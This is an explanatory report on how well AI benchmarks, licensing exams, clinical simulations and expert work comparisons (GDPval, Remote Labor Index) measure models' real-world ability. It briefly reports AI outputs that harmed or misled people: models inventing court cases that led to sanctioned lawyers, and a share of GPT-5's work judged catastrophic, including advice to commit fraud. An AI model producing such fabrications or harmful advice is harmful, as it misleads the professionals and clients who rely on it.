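The review is itself an expert judgement, and not an especially reliable one. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, including some of the most widely quoted. It shows that most scores come with little evidence that they predict real work, but a benchmark can predict real work well even if its authors didn't provide that evidence.

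### Why a score can be too low

A model can also be more capable than its score suggests. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model to perform at its best. Epoch AI's scores have differed from other testers' scores for the same model on the same benchmark, which it attributes to differences in settings such as the prompt. Testers often do not report these settings, so the cause is hard to trace. A model that has solved a problem may also lose marks by getting the answer format wrong. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format.

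Cost also limits scores. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which Anthropic's agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer, for about $20,000. A benchmark with 100 tasks of that size would cost $2 million per model, so benchmark designers choose smaller tasks and cap the spending on each one. It is doubtful how much capability these limits hide. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best when models get more computing power to think with, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount. A capped test may therefore greatly understate what a government or a large company could achieve with a model, but be fairly accurate for a customer on an ordinary budget.

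Agents also fail for reasons that have little to do with skill. They may run into a website's limit on requests or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Kapoor and colleagues say that scores on some web benchmarks have depended on how often agents met a CAPTCHA. When they had an agent publish an iPhone app, people had to step in five times, but only once because the agent made a mistake.

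Discounting obstacles such as CAPTCHAs makes sense for someone who wants to know what agents may soon be able to do. A company that plans to leave an agent running overnight has less reason to discount them, because a CAPTCHA that nobody is there to solve stops the work as completely as a lack of ability would.

### Ceiling and floor

Kapoor and colleagues mostly want to know the best a model can do with enough attempts and some help, while the company with the overnight agent needs to know what the model gets right every time. An ordinary benchmark score is an average over single attempts and lies somewhere between the two.

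If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and every time with probability pᵏ. The two results move apart quickly:

| Success on one attempt | At least once in 4 attempts | 4 times out of 4 | 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 6% | less than 0.01% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 66% | 12% |
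| 97% | over 99.99% | 89% | 54% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 96% | 82% |

The last column also applies to a job with 20 steps that all have to go right. A model that scores 97% on a benchmark of single steps would finish such a job without an error only about half the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes.

In practice, repeated attempts at the same task are rarely independent. In the METR results described earlier, GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks near the limit of its abilities every time and another third never. Its average on those tasks was one half, with a floor (the share it always solved) of about one-third and a ceiling (the share it solved at least once) of about two-thirds. A company can tolerate these failures more easily if it can find out which tasks the model always gets right and give it only those.

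Humanity's First Exam, a test of simple questions by Kelly and colleagues at Google, measures a model's ceiling and its floor. The ceiling is how often the model succeeds on at least one of four tries, and the floor is how often it succeeds on every try, including tries at closely related versions of the question. The five best models were nearly tied on single tries and reached a ceiling of 100%, but their floor averaged 86%. The ceilings of 12 representative models barely differed, ranging from 98.5% to 100%, while their floors ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

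Questions this simple cannot show how often a model will fail at, say, accounting. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less on these than on text. A firm that works only with text should expect fewer such errors than the overall figures suggest, while one that uses a model to read floor plans or X-rays has more reason for concern.

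### Hardt's defence of rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt is interested in why they worked anyway. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which introduces his 2025 book of the same name, points out that researchers broke the rules of statistics for decades by putting their test questions online and competing over them instead of locking them away. The field still advanced, and benchmarks drove much of that progress.

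Hardt explains that the models' ranking held up across datasets, although their accuracy scores did not carry over even between similar ones. Image-recognition models ranked in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built ImageNot, a messy collection of web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

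If this held for language models, benchmarks would still be useful to a buyer even if the critics were right about nearly everything. Contamination and artificial tasks might inflate every score, but the best model on the test would still be the best choice. However, a company cannot learn from a ranking whether even the best model is good enough to use. For that it needs to know the level of performance, which Hardt says does not transfer.

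Hardt also doubts that rankings of language models are as stable as the old ones. The designs in the ImageNot comparison were all trained on the same data, but nobody outside a company knows what data it used to train its language model. A model may rank higher because its developer prepared it better for the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. His remedy is to give all the models the same additional training on the task, known as fine-tuning, before testing them.

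Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. When they tested the models as released, rankings on one benchmark poorly predicted rankings on another. When they first gave the models equal preparation, the rankings agreed closely. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect on two mathematics benchmarks, using a method that needs no training examples for the task. Both results suggest that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from unequal preparation, and that the order of the models' potential is fairly consistent across benchmarks.

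A model's potential matters most to a company that intends to fine-tune it for its own work. Most customers use a model as released, with whatever preparation it has already had, so the relevant result for them is the discouraging one about released models. Zhang and colleagues say that direct testing remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. Testers can also apply the remedy only to models that their developers allow others to fine-tune. In addition, all 24 comparisons were with other benchmarks. If no benchmark measures code quality, their rankings can agree perfectly and still not reflect the difference that METR's maintainers saw between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

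Hardt also warns that a ranking combining many tasks is like an election in which each task acts as a voter, and voting theory shows that no way of counting the votes is perfect. The more varied the tasks are, the more the ranking depends on irrelevant changes. On popular combined benchmarks, for example, adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

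Epoch AI nevertheless combines 41 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rather than a vote. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the method compares two benchmarks using models tested on both. If those models scored much lower on one, the method treats it as harder and adjusts for that when rating a model tested only on that benchmark. The index can therefore compare models that never took the same test, and it keeps working after individual benchmarks become saturated.

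Combining benchmarks into a single number makes sense only if they broadly agree, and they do. In Epoch AI's analysis, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. Rohit Krishnan objected that abilities go together in people, but nobody knows which ones do in language models. These correlations are a partial answer, since a model that is good at mathematics tests tends to be good at coding tests too.

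The agreement is probably weaker among the models that a buyer would consider. METR's time horizon results go back to GPT-2 XL, from 2019, which would score below a 2025 model on almost any test. Similarly, reading and arithmetic scores agree closely among children aged five to 15, because older children do better at both, but much less closely among 15-year-olds alone. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and adds that some of its correlations rest on only a few models.

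It also does not establish why the scores are correlated. Models may have something like the general intelligence that psychologists measure in people. Or companies may work on every important field before each release, for instance by buying training data for mathematics, coding and law separately. Either would produce the same correlations, but a general ability should also help with work that no benchmark covers, whereas separate efforts would not help in an occupation that companies had neglected, however high the index rose.

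A single score also hides each model's particular strengths. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension dominates benchmark results, and it calls the pattern that remains "Claudiness," after Anthropic's Claude models. So two models with the same index score can differ in ways that matter for a given job.

The index is useful for tracking the field's progress and ruling out models that are far behind. Epoch AI itself still lists it as an open question whether a higher index means better work. To answer it, people who know the job would need to rank real work done by several models of the same generation, then compare that ranking with the one on the index.

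## Can the examinations that license professionals certify a model?

Few patients can judge how good their doctor is, so they rely on a licence, which the doctor earned partly by passing examinations. Language models now pass many of the same examinations. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared its results on academic and professional tests with those of human candidates, and other researchers reported that it had passed the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-4 also passed Japan's medical licensing examination, though it sometimes chose answers that a doctor must never choose. In 2025 the company OpenEvidence announced that its AI had scored 100% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, asks how people would have reacted if it had done badly. They might have seen a weakness in the tool or dismissed the exam as unlike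 real medicine.

### Why a pass is informative about a person

A licensing exam tests a small part of a job, yet a pass supports a conclusion about the whole of it. Applied to exams, Rohit Krishnan's explanation of why tests work on people runs as follows:

1. The exam samples a few of the skills that the job requires.
2. In people, those skills go together with many others that the exam leaves out.
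3. Examiners know this from earlier candidates, and they set the questions and the pass mark accordingly.
4. The new candidate resembles the earlier ones, so the same skills should go together in this person too.

There is good evidence that people who are good at one skill tend to be good at others. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a general factor underlies performance on many mental tests, and psychologists still build on the idea. Shared training strengthens the link, since someone who has learned enough pharmacology to pass a medical exam has usually also spent years around patients.

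Exam scores are only moderately linked to job performance, however. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, the researcher Deborah Raji objects that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how well even real doctors perform. That is probably too sweeping, because Sackett and colleagues found a correlation of .40 between job knowledge tests and job performance across occupations. But with a correlation of that size, many people could pass the exam and still do the job badly, which is one reason medical boards also require years of supervised practice.

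Exams also don't test for mistakes that people almost never make. No bar exam checks whether candidates would invent a court case and cite it to a judge, because hardly anyone would do that by accident. Language models invent cases often enough to have caused trouble in court. In 2025, a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers who had cited fake cases generated by AI. The incident shows a kind of failure that examiners have no reason to test for in people, though it doesn't prove that the model involved had passed the bar exam or that the lawyers trusted it because of an exam.

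A model can also be good at one medical skill and worse at a related one. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who scored models on five areas of clinical reasoning. The models were very accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors normally make that list in order to reach a final diagnosis. A high score on final diagnoses would therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles a patient whose illness is still unclear. Doctors may also find differential diagnosis harder, so the comparison would be more informative if it included their scores.

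Rao and colleagues combined the scores for the five areas by plotting them as a polygon and measuring its area, which penalises uneven skill. On a regular five-sided chart, a model that scores 90% in four areas and 40% in the fifth has an average of 80%, but its polygon covers only 63% of the maximum area. Licensing exams that require a pass in every subject also penalise uneven skill.

### Tests built for a different population

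*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that passing a human exam is not evidence of a model's wider ability, because examiners calibrated the exam on people. The paper compares the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

Their argument relies on a property called measurement invariance. Suppose that a test item measures some trait ξ. A simple model of a person's answer X is

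X = α + λξ + ε

where α is a constant, ε is noise, and λ, the loading, shows how strongly the trait affects the answer. The item is invariant between two groups if people with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Without invariance, equal scores in the two groups need not mean equal amounts of the trait.

Sühr and colleagues tried this on a personality test item meant to measure open-mindedness, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things." In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading was .60, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers (.60 squared). When they gave the test to GPT-4 a hundred times, the loading was .25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6%.

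This is weaker evidence about licensing exams than it may appear, because it concerns personality and a 2023 model. The hundred answers also came from one model, while the human answers came from 470 different people. If GPT-4 has a fixed level of open-mindedness, or none, its answers vary only at random, which would produce a low loading. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. To test a bar exam in the same way, researchers would need many different models and a record of how well each did legal work.

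Still, the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to certify a model based on a human exam, and they can't rely on the evidence that examiners gathered on people. A pass does show directly that the model can answer the kind of questions on the exam, which is useful for a product that answers such questions, such as a revision tool for students. It doesn't prove that the model can do the rest of a lawyer's or doctor's work.

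The same reasoning applies to claims that a model has beaten professionals. Sühr and colleagues note that the stable rankings Hardt described hold only among models with the same training data. People and models never have the same training, so a model that outscores doctors on one exam may not outscore them on another.

### Borrowing the methods instead of the questions

Psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and traits, also offers techniques that researchers can recalibrate on models. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* that benchmarks should adopt these techniques. Their paper is compatible with that of Sühr and colleagues, although its title sounds like a direct reply. Sühr and colleagues also want measurement theory applied to AI, with new tests designed for it.

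The central technique is item response theory. Most benchmarks count every correct answer equally. Item response theory instead estimates an ability θ for each model, along with a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question. The probability that the model answers correctly is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, determines how quickly that chance rises with ability. Analysts usually set the scale so that abilities in the calibration group have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

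If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5, an average model (θ = 0) has an 18% chance of answering correctly and a very strong one (θ = 2) has an 82% chance, so the answer is good evidence of which kind of model gave it. With a discrimination of only 0.5, the chances would be 38% and 62%, and the answer would be much weaker evidence. For multiple-choice questions, Zhuang and colleagues add a third quantity for the chance that a weak model guesses correctly.

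The method can also find bad questions. A negative discrimination value means that better models are more likely to get the question wrong, which usually points to an error. In SQuAD, a reading test, the question with the most negative value asked why demand for rentals had fallen, and the answer key was "demand for higher quality housing increased". A developer can look for such questions automatically instead of paying experts to reread thousands of questions.

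Adaptive testing uses the same formula to choose questions. The GRE, an exam for admission to graduate schools, works this way. The program asks a question, updates its estimate of the candidate's ability, and picks a next question near that level. In item response theory, a question gives a²P(1 − P) units of information, where a is the question's discrimination and P is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. This is greatest when P is 50%. With a discrimination of 1.5, a question gives 0.56 units if a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly and 0.11 if it has a 95% chance. Thirty questions at the 50% level therefore give as much information as about 158 at the 95% level.

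That could save a lot of money. Zhuang and colleagues say that running one model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, costs $10,000 or takes 4,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They also cite work that estimated models' scores on all of MMLU, which has thousands of questions, from 100 selected ones. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) adds that item response theory lets evaluators compare models that took different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index makes such comparisons.

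But an efficient estimate of ability is a poor basis for a licence. An ability score of 1.6 means a model is 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the models used for calibration, all of which may be unfit to treat patients. The choice of those models is also doubtful. Sühr and colleagues point out that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them versions of a few originals.

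Adaptive testing also assumes that a candidate who can answer hard questions can answer easy ones. But Humanity's First Exam showed that strong models can fail simple questions. An adaptive test would soon stop giving a strong model such easy questions, so it would miss these failures. This hardly matters for ranking models, but it matters a great deal for a licence, because a doctor who solves rare cases but occasionally misreads a simple dose is dangerous.

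### AMIE's clinical examination

AI researchers have also copied medicine's practical examination, the OSCE. In 2025, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google used this format to test AMIE, a language model system built to interview patients and diagnose them.

Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios supplied by medical providers in Canada, Britain and India. They held text conversations with AMIE and with a group of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the primary care physicians. Specialist physicians who rated the consultations scored AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors scored it higher on 25 of 26, which included aspects of communication such as empathy.

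This tests far more than a written exam does, because AMIE had to decide what to ask and treat the patient decently while asking. The format favoured AMIE, though, because text is a language model's usual medium. Doctors seldom meet a new patient by text chat, and they could not look at the patient, hear a cough or press on an abdomen. The study therefore gives good evidence about online text consultations but much less about consultations in a clinic.

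### Microsoft's diagnostic test

Microsoft's test concentrates on reasoning. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has come to hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or model can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

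A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone specifically asks for it. If the original doctors never ran the requested test, this model makes up a plausible result. An early version answered "Not Available", which revealed that the test would not help with the diagnosis. Physicians who checked 508 of the model's replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis. Another model marks the final answer against a rubric that physicians wrote, and a program adds up the cost of the visits and tests.

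Microsoft's entry, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected the antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

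In the 2025 version of the study, MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20% and the best of them scored 41%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that the physicians had worked without textbooks or colleagues, which no doctor does in practice. Nori and colleagues had banned search engines because the cases and their answers are online, but the ban also changed what the test measured.

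Microsoft answered part of this objection in the version that Science published in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the results were:

| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Complex journal cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
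| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but left them 47 points behind. The gap on the emergency cases was smaller, at 33 points, but it is more important because these cases are closer to what doctors see every day.

A 2025 editorial in the journal NEJM AI was titled *When It Comes to Benchmarks, Humans Are the Only Way*. Microsoft's results show that such comparisons depend heavily on which humans take part and under what conditions. The physicians in the 2025 version were all generalists, and each worked alone. In practice they would refer many of these patients to a specialist or discuss them with a team, and Microsoft tested neither. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether a hospital team would be the fairer comparison. The number of people also matters. In *AgentClinic*, another test with simulated patients,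 three physicians averaged 54%, with a margin of 28.5 points either way. The best model scored 62%, so the comparison could not establish whether it was better or worse than a doctor.

It is also unclear how much of the success on Microsoft's test was due to MAI-DxO's panel and how much to the underlying model. MAI-DxO can run on models from several companies. In the 2025 version, o3 scored 78.6% without the panel and 81.9% with it, with no spending limit in either case. The panel mainly helped by cutting the cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 a case. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that much of the improvement in the newer study also came from stronger underlying models.

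### What simulated patients leave out

In the hand sanitiser case, the patient admitted drinking it as soon as the panel asked. A real patient might have denied it. Simulated patients know their case, answer in clear language and have no reason to hide anything. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes working out a diagnosis from unstructured and incomplete information as central to medical training and clinicians' daily work. A simulation that turns a muddled history into a clean file removes that work from the test.

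The journal cases also include no healthy people. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that this kept them from measuring how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease that isn't there. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients with a certain symptom have a rare disease. A system that detects the disease in 80% of those who have it, and wrongly diagnoses it in 5% of the others, would find eight real cases and raise about 50 false alarms. Testing it only on sick patients would reveal the 80% detection rate but not the false alarms, some of which would lead to biopsies or harmful drugs.

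Results change even more when untrained people use the model. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Ram, 2026) cites a randomised study of models as medical assistants for the general public, which found a gap of 61 percentage points between the models' performance in evaluation and their performance when patients used them. Ram attributes this gap to the assumptions behind the evaluation rather than to badly written questions. A test may supply every relevant symptom and mark the model's answer, but patients may leave symptoms out, misunderstand the answer or not act on it. A model could therefore deserve a licence to advise doctors, who know which facts matter, but not one to advise the public.

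Practical examinations of this kind stop at Miller's third level, "shows how". Microsoft plans to go further in a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has not given a start date. EconoTimes reports that real patients will talk to MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study would measure agreement with doctors more directly than patients' health, unless the researchers also follow what happens to the patients.

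### Licensing AI in stages

If no single exam is enough, a regulator could require AI systems to progress as doctors do, from written tests to supervised practice, before working independently. *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, a 2025 article in JAMA Internal Medicine, asked whether it was time to license AI. Harvard Medicine, the magazine of Harvard Medical School, describes something close to the early stages of this process. Clinicians would choose the task and set the score a model must reach before clinical testing, and realistic preclinical trials would then be used to check for harms that benchmarks can't show. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state and the Food and Drug Administration both approved.

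In January 2026 Utah let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew certain prescriptions, a much narrower permission than a medical licence. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could act without them.

Even if physicians found no errors in 250 supervised renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level, or about 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. A newly qualified doctor also starts independent practice with an uncertain error rate, but one doctor sees a limited number of patients, and colleagues will probably notice a bad pattern before it harms thousands. A model can repeat the same mistake everywhere at once, so regulators would need either a longer supervised stage or continued spot checks after it.

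Updates also make licensing a model difficult, because a company can replace the model inside a product overnight, whereas a doctor who passed last year still has much the same knowledge and habits. Nori and colleagues count it as an advantage that MAI-DxO can switch from one model to another, but a licence based on its results with one model would be weak evidence about the next. Repeating the full process for every update would be safe but slow, and might keep patients on an outdated model. A regulator could instead rerun the written and simulated tests each time, which is cheap, and repeat supervised practice only after a large change. It would then have to decide which changes count as large, and developers would have an interest in that decision.

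A licence also makes its holder answerable. A doctor who harms patients through negligence can lose the right to practise, and that risk encourages care. Withdrawing a model's licence punishes only the company behind it. Sühr and colleagues worry that describing models in human terms helps companies shift blame onto their products. They point to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in which Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. Calling software a practitioner could make it easier to shift blame, unless the law still holds the developer or the clinic liable for what the software does.

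These objections are strongest against a general licence. A medical licence can be broad because examiners have reason to think that a doctor who passed will cope with much that the exam left out and will recognise when to refer a patient. Nobody has shown this for models. Permission to renew a named class of drugs for adults already taking them requires far less trust, because a regulator can test nearly everything it covers.

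## What do professionals find when they compare a model's work with a colleague's?

Several groups now test models by judging their finished work, as a client would judge a commissioned report or floor plan. They collect work that professionals have already done, give a model the same assignment, and ask experts to compare the results. In February 2026, the two best-known tests of this kind had very different results. Experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in 74% of comparisons on OpenAI's GDPval, but in about 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

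### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*, started from the American economy. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. This gave 44 occupations, from lawyers to property managers, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. The test then has five steps:

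1. A professional writes a task based on work from their own career, with a request, any files needed to carry it out, and the finished product. The writers have 14 years of experience on average.
2. Other people in the field check that the task is realistic and clear. Each task gets at least three such reviews, and five on average.
3. A model receives the same request and files and produces its own version.
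4. Another professional from the same occupation sees both versions without labels and decides which is better, or calls a tie. This usually takes more than an hour.
5. OpenAI repeats the comparison with three attempts by the model and three graders for each attempt.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours each on average. OpenAI reports results on 220 of them, so each model goes through 1,980 comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one task, in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a client. The model gets the client's request and a price list, and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and deliver a spreadsheet.

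The comparison is not perfectly blind, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who recognized AI writing could have marked it up or down based on their opinion of it.

### Counting wins and ties

The 74% combines wins and ties. In February 2026, graders preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in 14%. Brand and Burnham give the same breakdown for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, and the remaining rows follow from it.

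| | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2, highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers the model's work | 60% | 50% |
| Tie | 14% | 21% |
| Grader prefers the professional's work | 26% | 29% |
| Wins plus ties | 74% | 71% |
| What an equally good colleague would get | 57% | 60.5% |

As the last row shows, a model that is equal to a colleague scores above 50% when ties are added to wins. If the two tie 14% of the time, each wins half of the other 86%, so the model's wins and ties total 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was 17 points above that level. The other version's total was only three points lower, but it was only about 10 points above its own equality level, which was higher because it tied more often. When OpenAI launched the test in 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6% wins and ties, so it was somewhat further from equality than that number suggests.

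Nobody knows how high the share of wins could go. Another GDPval task is to write an email answering a question about a government savings plan. Once a reply is correct, complete and polite, a better one may not exist, so even a flawless model would mostly tie on tasks like this. Brand and Burnham therefore prefer the combined figure. But that figure probably can't reach 100% either, because graders often disagree about which version is better. When OpenAI asked more experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its version better in 23% of cases.

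The February scores are already out of date. By May 2026, OpenAI had reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4, according to *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Patwardhan and colleagues planned to replace the human work with the work of increasingly strong models when the test neared saturation.

Artificial Analysis has its own version of GDPval, GDPval-AA, which uses a model to compare models' work with each other's. Vellum, a software company, reproduces scores of 1853 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1824 for Claude Opus 5 on the second edition. If the points follow the Elo system used in chess, a lead of d points means an expected share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so Fable 5.1 should win about 54% of their comparisons. The scores can help a buyer choose between the two models, but they no longer show how either compares with a human professional.

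### What a win rate is worth to an employer

Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a model would save if a professional tried it once, checked the result, and redid the task whenever the result wasn't good enough. If the model takes M minutes, the check takes R, the professional's own work takes H, and the model succeeds with probability w, the expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

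On the 220 tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work themselves and 109 minutes to check a model's output. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%. A professional who tries GPT-5 first, checks its output and redoes the task when the output falls short would therefore take about 360 minutes on average, which is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. Without the checking and redoing, GPT-5 would look 90 times as fast. GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, would have made the professional slower.

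With these times, a model has to succeed in about 28% of tasks before it saves any time. At 83%, the expected time would fall to about three hours, less than half of what the professional needs alone. The calculation assumes that the checker notices every bad result, so it leaves out the consequences of missing one. It also leaves out the time offices already spend checking people's work, which makes the model look worse by comparison.

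How bad the failures are matters as much as how often they happen, but the win rate counts a slightly weaker report and a dangerous one equally as losses. Experts rated nearly half of GPT-5's losing work as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losing work as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that was catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, around 2% of all its work was catastrophic. An office that gave it 50 such tasks a week could expect about one catastrophic result.

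### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI started with work that clients had already bought. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on Upwork supplied past projects, and the team kept 240 of the 550 it first collected. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, and the work the freelancer delivered. The freelancers reported spending a median of 11.5 hours on a project, though a few very long projects raised the average to 28.9 hours. One project, a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds, took 60 hours.

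Three graders compare the agent's work on each project with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between graders, but this proves little because graders will agree on most projects when almost all of them fail. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time. Overall agreement at such low pass rates can't show whether graders agree about the good work, which would be more informative.

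The best scores have risen quickly. Scale Labs listed the October 2026 result on its leaderboard. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

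GPT-6 Astra came second in October with 20.83%, one project behind the top model, so the index can't show which of the two is better at freelance work.

Part of the rise came from giving agents more resources. At launch, they had one hour and $30 per project. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. A second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the work or the money ran out. Without a score for an older model in the new setup, nobody can say how much each change contributed. But better models must account for a good part of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 8.3% in the same setup, about half of Fable 5's score.

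The automation rate can also make steady progress look sudden. If a logo improves from very poor to nearly acceptable, the rate stays the same, but a small further improvement can make the whole project count. Scale Labs also compares agents with each other, and those comparisons showed regular gains while the automation rate was still close to zero. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger sample in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers who judged how AI handled over 6,000 text-based tasks, and found broad, gradual improvement with little sign of abrupt jumps.

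### Why one test gave 74% and the other 4%

The kind of work explains most of the difference. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, and its products are usually documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that graders could judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of design, video, architecture and music. Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index* counts 72 file types in that benchmark and 24 in GDPval. Models have long been weaker with images and 3D shapes than with text. In the Remote Labor Index's original analysis, 45.6% of failures involved poor quality, including drawings that looked like a child's, and 14.8% involved inconsistencies, such as a house that changed from one view to the next. Many of the early successes were in sound effects, logos and report writing.

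The freelance projects take about four times as long on average, but that probably explains little of the gap. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found no such decline, and success rose slightly with the time a project had taken a person. A model can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a trained musician could transcribe quickly. The decline on GDPval may have more to do with what the longer tasks involve than with how long they take.

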